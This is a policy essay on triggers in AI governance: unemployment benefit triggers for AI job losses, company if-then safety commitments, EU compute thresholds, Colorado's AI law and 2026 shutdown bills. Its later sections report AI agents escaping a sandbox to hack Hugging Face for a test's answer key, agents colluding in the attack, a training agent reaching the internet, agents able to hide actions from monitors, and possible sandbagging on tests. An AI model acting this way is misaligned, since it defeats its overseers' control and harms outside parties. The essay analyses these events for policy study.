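Better data would help somewhat. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require major companies to report layoffs related to AI, according to CBS News. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* explains that a later bill from Warner and Senator Ted Budd relies on voluntary data and would not let agencies hold a company's refusal to take part against it. These reports might be useful for research but would make a poor trigger, because a company whose taxes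 could rise if it reported AI layoffs would have a reason to blame the economy instead.

The case for extending unemployment benefits regardless of what caused the job losses seems strong. Laid-off workers need the money just as much whatever the reason, and mistakenly blaming AI does little harm if the recipients really are unemployed. The case for ignoring the cause is weaker for a tax on AI companies, which could reasonably object to paying for job losses they did not cause. It is also weaker for retraining, because someone whose occupation is disappearing may need different help from someone waiting out a recession.

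### Slow job losses

Ignoring the cause does not solve every problem, because most unemployment triggers assume a sudden recession. AI might instead displace people gradually. Suppose that unemployment starts at 4 percent and rises by 0.4 points a year in every state. These are the times at which each condition would be met:

| Trigger | Condition | Time until met |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's higher tax rates | U-4 above 5% | Less than 2.5 years |
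| Economic Policy Institute's second tier | Unemployment at 5%, or 1.3 times its previous low | 2.5 years |
| Schatz's government response | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Just over 4 years |
| Extended Benefits, total rate | At least 6.5%, and 110% of an earlier year's rate | Just over 6 years |
| Wyden's 52 weeks | 8.5% | Just over 11 years |
| Sahm rule | 0.5 points above the low of the past 12 months | Never |

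The Sahm rule would never trigger, because unemployment rises by only 0.4 points in any twelve months. Extended Benefits would start after six years, but if unemployment then leveled off at 6.5 percent, the look-back rule would end them about six months later.

These triggers would also miss people who move to worse-paid work, because they still count as employed. Bores's wage indicator could detect some of that lost pay, but only if someone could separate AI's effect on wages from other causes.

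## AI companies' if-then commitments

The triggers proposed for AI job losses exist only as bills and policy ideas. Since 2023, AI companies have had triggers for other dangers, namely that a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, or could escape its developers' control. These triggers are if-then commitments, promises that if a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place or stop work. No legislature enacted them. In 2026, as models neared the most serious thresholds, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed one.

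### A bargain between people who disagree about dates

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* that people who disagree about when a danger will come can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while those who expect such models in the distant future, or never, will expect it to require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

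The bargain depends on the two sides making different forecasts, so one side will be wrong. If the skeptics are wrong, they will face burdens they never expected, and they may want to renegotiate just as the condition is about to be met.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. A model with that expertise would make it available to all its users. The commitment starts with a "tripwire", the capability that makes new safeguards necessary. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that he has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests a threshold of a 10 percent chance of success for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000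 and six months.

If a model has that ability, the company may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The company must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A company that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development earlier, when tests show that the model is near the tripwire.

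It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they could make the weapon, but running it would be irresponsible. Researchers can instead have novices make a harmless substitute in the laboratory, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have human experts advise novices over chat, and test whether a model answers the novices' questions as well as the experts did. In 2024 most evaluations were simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably can't guide someone through a whole project, but a good score does not show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggests making the safeguards mandatory when a model seems close to the tripwire.

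Even a laboratory trial can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 20 novices attempt the substitute tasks with a model's help and all fail. If each had a 10 percent chance of success, Karnofsky's threshold, all 20 would still fail about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To get that probability below 5 percent, at least 29 novices would have to try and fail.

The safeguards need testing too. A "red team" tries to get the dangerous advice out of the model, and approves the protections only if it can't. For the security of the weights, companies have used guidelines from the research organization RAND, which set out the protection needed against different kinds of attackers.

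Karnofsky described this work as "experimenting and prototyping". He did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long. He hoped regulators could build on the practices that worked, perhaps within about two years.

### From one company to about a dozen

Anthropic published the first such policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and required stricter safeguards at higher levels for more capable models. Anthropic specified levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. If its models advanced faster than it could apply the safeguards, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety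 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind also published a Frontier Safety Framework. The early policies differed in how much they left to later judgment. OpenAI barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but planned to choose among them case by case, which made its policy closer to a standby power.

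At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set risk thresholds and to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". By the end of 2025, about a dozen companies had published such policies.

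The first thresholds seem to have worked much as Karnofsky hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy made such safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and that their cost was reasonable. This is the company's own assessment, but other companies have since introduced similar filters. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached its High threshold for biology, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

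### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, call it the policy's most significant update yet.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the question either. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

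Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But its uncertainty weakened its public case, and US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. It concluded that government engagement was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds".

The third reason was that the higher levels might require safeguards no company could build alone. RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

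Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, roughly as Congress did in 1987 when it kept the Gramm-Rudman law but raised the deficit targets. Anthropic rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and its choice made the retreat easier to see.

The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will publish safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grade its own progress toward them. It will also report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances. The old policy was close to a hard trigger, at least on paper, but the new reports are weaker than even a soft trigger because Anthropic publishes them on a schedule,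 regardless of what its models can do.

Defenders of the change mostly point to competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member preferred that the company respond flexibly rather than tie itself "to the mast". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation.

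Critics replied that Anthropic had promised to bind itself in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now thought no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company accountable. The opening post accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

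Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But most of these reasons were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and recognized that it might be unable to build the later safeguards alone. It expected governments to be ready to act by the time it needed them, so its pledge depended on the political will that a trigger is supposed to make unnecessary.

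Some critics go further and argue that people worried about AI should have pressed for direct regulation, such as legal liability or limits on data centers, instead of spending years on evaluations and company policies. Defenders answer that campaigns for an immediate pause achieved even less, and that company policies became a model for laws. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

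### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

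On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to take over commands on the computer running it. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

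This evidence was much clearer than Anthropic's evidence on biology. Researchers can test whether a model can break into computers by letting it attack their own, but they cannot test whether it helps novices build a biological weapon by letting them build one. An if-then commitment may therefore have a good indicator for one danger and a poor one for another.

The table compares the framework with what OpenAI reported doing.

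| Framework of April 2025 | OpenAI's actions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | On August 18, it was still planning the update |
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | On August 7, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls |
| Sufficiently minimize the risks during development | It isolated Astra more strictly, monitored its use of tools, and held back its largest training run until August 28 |
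| Sufficiently minimize the risks before release | On September 1, it judged the safeguards sufficient |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule about halting development. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on August 7 and not resumed until it had settled on a Critical standard, but it continued some development under tighter controls. The framework gives the strict reading some support, because it requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as those already there.

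OpenAI can reply that it formally declared the model Critical only on September 1 and had specified stronger controls by then. The rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards, so the company can end the halt by writing a standard. A separate rule requires the safeguards to be good enough, but OpenAI also judges whether they are.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" makes the judgment hard to check. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had objected that the standard for the High level was vague enough to fit any level of danger. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has filters and monitoring to catch what the model does not refuse. But the framework sets no numerical threshold,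 so nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5 percent is enough.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release may well help defenders, since researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and its developer, Mozilla, had begun to fix them. In 2024 Karnofsky had described Critical as the level that would trigger a pause in further development, but two years later OpenAI was releasing models at that level with restrictions on who could use them.

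### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026, mostly after incidents in which its models acted without permission.

| Period | What OpenAI stopped | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| From July | Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The breach of Hugging Face, an AI platform, by OpenAI's models |
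| Two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | The same breach |
| From August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Evidence that Astra might be Critical |
| Until August 28 | The largest planned training run | Both of these |
| Late September to October 1 | Training of its most capable models | A research model that gained limited internet access |

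Only the pause of August 7 came directly from a written threshold. OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions both the breach and the evidence about Astra, while the September post links the pause to the breach. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, so a breach does not trigger them. The framework has a soft trigger for cases where OpenAI finds that its safeguards are not working as expected, which requires it only to check the information and review the safeguards.

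After the breach, OpenAI did more than its rules required, and it described its plans as going beyond its existing framework. Most of that framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company reported great cost and delay to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

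The September pause was similar. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached an outside chatbot. The company then had other AI agents attack its defenses. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, resumed training on October 1, and decided to keep its most advanced models off the internet during training until it had adequate safeguards.

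OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says the company delays models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which is in effect a standby power.

The framework may still have had some influence. OpenAI had defined the Critical level years before a model reached it, which made it harder for the company to stay silent when Astra did. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also credits the framework with guiding its response. But the broadest pauses came after incidents that, in Kingdon's terms, opened a policy window inside the company.

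### A rule that one company can cancel

The Reservoir Act's trigger changed the outcome only when the three bodies disagreed. An AI company's own rule can't have the same effect because the company can change it without outside approval. Whether the company pauses still depends on what it wants, since it can pause without a rule or drop the rule to avoid pausing.

A written commitment therefore matters only if breaking or changing it hurts the company. It usually does, because employees, customers and journalists may object. Anthropic faced such objections in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has also changed often, reaching version 3.4 on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. Many of these changes may be harmless, but frequent revision makes it harder for outsiders to notice the important ones.

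At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders recommends what to do, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In May 2026, the company published a separate document for its new legal duties and kept its practices beyond those duties in the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). It can presumably still change those practices by itself.

Outside assessors would solve part of the problem. They can make a false claim of safety much riskier, but they cannot order a pause. In November OpenAI announced a first phase of assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, whose staff would work on site (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, had already found a weakness that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times'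 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

Better access will not remove the uncertainty about what a model can do. A model may perform better when someone gives it new tools or different instructions, so OpenAI treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a tripwire capability. Companies can act when they cannot rule one out, as Anthropic did with its level 3 safeguards. This works while the safeguards are not too burdensome, but a company will be much less willing to stop development for months because of a capability its model may not have.

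A company must also consider rivals who have promised nothing. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if someone who ignored them was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's clause is narrower. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it has confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

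If every company had such a clause and the least careful one released a Critical model with hardly any protection, each of the others could reduce its safeguards to slightly above that level, on the grounds that the danger already existed. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but each company would decide for itself whether it had met it.

### Conditions that people would once have written

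Some critics argue for "retroactive" if-then commitments. They suggest that a careful person in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if models began to deceive people or pretend to have the goals their developers wanted. Models have since done such things, or come close. The critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made that promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

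One reply is that nobody knows what conditions people would have written. Someone who writes the list in 2026 can choose conditions that models have already met and leave out the rest. People also learn over time what their early tests measure. Someone in 2020 might well have proposed a pause once a model passed a hard biology exam, but Anthropic found that passing such tests does not show that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon. Others add that a pause in 2023 would have ruled out years of useful safety research on newer models, and would have prevented little harm because the models of that time were not very dangerous.

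The critics answer that doubt about whether a model has met a condition is a reason to pause, since waiting for certainty may mean waiting too long. They also have a point that a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to treat a threshold as less important than it once seemed. Writing the threshold down early was meant to guard against this.

The objection is weak as a claim about duty, because nobody made these promises. It is more convincing as a warning about promises that companies did make, such as Anthropic's. A company could partly protect against this by stating in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a threshold. For example, it might promise to apply the strictest safeguards once a model passes the quick biology tests, unless a trial with at least 29 novices ends with no successes. The company could still abandon that rule, but would have a harder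 time claiming that new evidence had changed its mind.

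## AI laws with compute thresholds and postponed start dates

AI companies cannot repeal a statute the way they can drop their own commitments. Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have enacted AI rules that apply once a model passes a compute threshold or on a set date. The EU's compute threshold took effect on schedule in August 2025. The EU then postponed its rules for high-risk AI uses days before they were due to start, and Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone had enforced it.

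### The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. These companies must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Nobody can measure systemic risk directly, so the Act uses a compute threshold. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), the Act presumes it is capable enough to pose a systemic risk.

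A common estimate of the total is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, each parameter accounts for about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it. Here are two invented models, one on each side of the threshold:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Presumed systemic risk |
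|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 16 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The second model was trained on 6 percent more text and is probably no more dangerous than the first. Any threshold creates pairs like this, and the Act leaves some room to correct them. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. The duties then apply by default, but the company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties still apply, and the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities.

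The company itself counts the operations, which gives it some freedom when a model is close to the threshold.

The European Commission may change the compute threshold as technology develops, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Similarly, the exchanges and the SEC can revise the thresholds for the American stock market circuit breaker without Congress. But the Commission must still choose to revise the compute threshold, and companies will lobby it.

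### Cheaper computing and longer reasoning

According to O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, legislators liked compute thresholds because training compute predicts a model's performance reasonably well and costs so much that only well-funded companies reach the threshold. In 2023, a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million.

That cost falls as chips improve. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, the same run would cost $25 million after five years, and the threshold would start to cover companies that its drafters meant to exempt. The first circuit breakers had the same problem because the exchanges had set them in points. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 addressed the problem by covering only models whose training also cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation. California's transparency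 law of 2025 defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ operations alone.

Changes in how companies train models let capable models stay under a compute threshold. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, used to take most of the computation. Companies now put more effort into later stages, especially reinforcement learning, and into letting the model reason at length before it answers.

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. It then has the model write 500 billion tokens of attempted solutions to hard problems and trains it on the results.

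Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so this stage adds 8 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10²³ operations. The total is 6.4 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold. Yet this stage may improve the model's mathematics and programming more than pretraining on trillions more tokens would.

The European threshold covers all the computation used in training, including reinforcement learning, but not the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 500 uses about 40 times as much computation per answer and may solve much harder problems, but its training total stays the same. Like the insured unemployment rate in Minnesota, this indicator can fail without anyone manipulating it.

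Lennart Heim, a researcher cited by O'Keefe and Frazier, argued in 2024 that reasoning models do not fundamentally challenge how governments use compute thresholds. That seems right where a threshold only identifies models for closer review, but less so where it determines which duties apply. Newer proposals would base thresholds on a company's total spending on AI research or computing, including the computing used to answer users.

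The United States had a federal compute threshold for a little over a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and his administration proposed detailed regulations in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without anyone else's agreement, just as a company can withdraw its own promise.

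### Europe's high-risk rules

The AI Act took force on August 1, 2024, but its main parts had different start dates:

| Part of the Act | Planned start | Delay after August 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | 6 months | Started on time |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | 12 months | Started on time |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | 24 months | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
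| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys | August 2, 2027 | 36 months | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The high-risk duties include managing risks, keeping documentation and providing for human oversight. Companies were counting on technical standards to learn what these duties meant in practice, but the European standards bodies were late. Some countries had also not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

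In November 2025 the Commission proposed a conditional start as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Once the Commission decided that standards and other support were adequate, the duties would begin six months later for uses such as hiring and twelve months later for regulated products. If it made no such decision, they would begin on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. The Commission argued that companies should not have to comply before they had the tools to do so.

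Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and turned the two backstop dates into fixed start dates. They wanted legal certainty, since a company cannot easily plan for a date that depends on a future decision in Brussels. The amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

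The Commission's version could have started the duties earlier than the final law, but never later. If the Commission had found the standards ready on December 1, 2026, the rules on hiring would have started in June 2027. But "adequate" support is a vague test, and under pressure from industry the Commission could have withheld that finding until the backstop date. The fixed dates avoid this problem, but if the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can use the same argument for another postponement.

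### Waiting for AI to do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a related condition, an "automatability trigger", in their paper for the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization. A regulation with this trigger would take effect only when AI tools can do most of the work of complying with it. The two say they generally disagree about regulating AI, so the idea is partly a compromise between them.

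Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exports certain AI models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make someone without advanced training 50 percent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halve the cost, compared with using the internet. Finding out whether a model does this takes human experts, whom a large company can afford and a small one may not. The bill would therefore start one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines that an automated system exists that

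- can tell whether the law covers a model,
- is wrong about at most 1 percent of the models it should clear and 1 percent of those it should catch,
- is available to every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per evaluation, and
- produces a summary that people can easily check.

The numbers are only illustrations. Such a law is meant to limit the cost of compliance for every company and to avoid regulating too early. O'Keefe and Frazier also hope it would encourage developers to build the tools, because they could expect a market for them.

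They acknowledge that the regulation might come too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools do. Automation also can't reduce some burdens, such as a mandatory six-month wait before releasing a model. And a malicious developer could use the automated test to train a model to get better at designing pathogens.

A trigger like this might also never fire. A tool that misses 1 percent of dangerous models would still catch all of the first 100 it examined about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To bring that probability below 5 percent, the Secretary would need a tool that caught all of 299 models already known to be dangerous. There may never be that many, and confirming each would take the slow laboratory trials that left Anthropic uncertain about its own models.

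The Secretary could accept weaker evidence, because the sample text leaves the matter to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". But the text sets no deadline for checking the evidence, so a Secretary who disliked the law could wait indefinitely. In practice, the trigger is close to a standby power. It also makes inaction the default, and if the tools never came, supporters of the regulation would need a new majority to remove the condition. A backstop date like the Commission's would fix this, but the law might then start before compliance was cheap.

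### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado used the simplest condition, a date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes a law that was to apply from February 1, 2026. Businesses that developed or used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses using it would also have to run a risk management program, complete impact assessments, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination.

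Governor Jared Polis signed the law on May 17, 2024, but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* (2024). They had more than 20 months to do so.

Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular session of 2025, and Polis called a special session that August. Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the original law, introduced a bill to rewrite it, according to a committee record from the Colorado General Assembly (2025). Legislators could not agree on the changes, so the final text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) still had a title about increasing transparency, but its only substantive change was to postpone the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Polis signed it on August 28, according to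 Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

The next attempt succeeded. Polis convened a working group, as the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended, and the eventual bill closely resembled the group's draft, according to Colorado Newsline's *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* (2026). In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement on April 27. Sponsors introduced the replacement on May 1, and by May 9 it had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 law had passed the House 41 to 22.

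The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management program, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must also help the person correct wrong data and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable". Rodriguez called his earlier law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

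Lawyers, including Jones Walker in *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), generally say that the 2024 law never took effect. But most of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), apparently including the repeal, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, six months after the old duties were due to start, so the 2024 law may technically apply in between. The question has had little practical importance because the court order prevents the attorney general from enforcing either law for now.

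That order also makes the new start date uncertain. Luitel (2026), in *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules*, explains that xAI has 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules to ask the court to block the law. The attorney general cannot act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules. If the attorney general adopted the rules on January 1, 2027, xAI filed on the last possible day, and the court ruled three months later, the attorney general could not act on violations that occurred before mid-May.

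The rules are due the same day businesses must start complying. Luitel, who builds compliance programs, compares this to giving contractors a new building code just before it applies. By October, business groups were objecting to the tight schedule, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

### Time to organize

Colorado's AI law failed even though it was set to take effect on a calendar date, which nobody could dispute or manipulate. Businesses knew what the law would cost them and when, while the people it would have protected from discrimination had not yet benefited. The opponents of Medicare's cost-cutting board had the same advantage during the years it had no members.

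The delay also gave the law new opponents. Colorado passed the law before Trump returned to office. The Justice Department later acted under a December 2025 executive order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Each approaching start date gave legislators a reason to revisit the law and gave its critics a chance to press for changes.

Supporters may have had little choice but to accept a delay, because Polis had doubts about the law even with a long one and might have vetoed a version that took effect immediately. Defenders of the rewrite can add that two years of negotiation produced a law nearly everyone could accept, though partly because it requires much less of businesses.

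The two parts of the EU's AI Act that were due to start within a year did so on time, while the EU postponed the two with later start dates. This is consistent with what happened in Colorado, but the postponed parts also covered many more companies and depended on standards that were not ready, so the longer wait cannot fully explain the postponements.

Drafters who want a law to survive can keep the delay short, finish the detailed rules well before the start date, and let the easiest duties begin at once. Illinois did some of this in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026), the state's new law requires certain large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but independent audits begin only in 2028. The delay gives the developers time to persuade legislators to drop the audits.

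## Bills of 2026 for emergency AI shutdowns and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of the month, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would let the federal government shut down an AI model in an emergency, and other proposals followed. Most would give an official a standby power, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a pause on advanced AI development that would start immediately and end when a regulator was ready to review new models.

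### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access, to test how well its models could break into computers. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that a model got out, took tens of thousands of actions and entered Hugging Face's servers to find the test's answer key.

METR, which investigated the breach, reported later in August that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked. It also found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

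The attack took place between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. An emergency law that relies on companies to report their own incidents would have produced no report from OpenAI before then.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

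### Bills that were ready before the crisis

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the breach. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything, so the breach can hardly have prompted it.

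Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day, developing it from a draft they had released in June. In Kingdon's terms, the solutions were ready when the problem got attention. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, used Kingdon's window metaphor in a statement from Obernolte's office, saying, "The window to get AI policy right is closing."

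The November midterm elections seemed to widen the opportunity for such bills. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

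It is less clear that these voters want emergency shutdown powers. Many communities also passed ballot measures against data centers, but Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that those campaigns were mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

President Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces", could also veto any bill the new majorities pass. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

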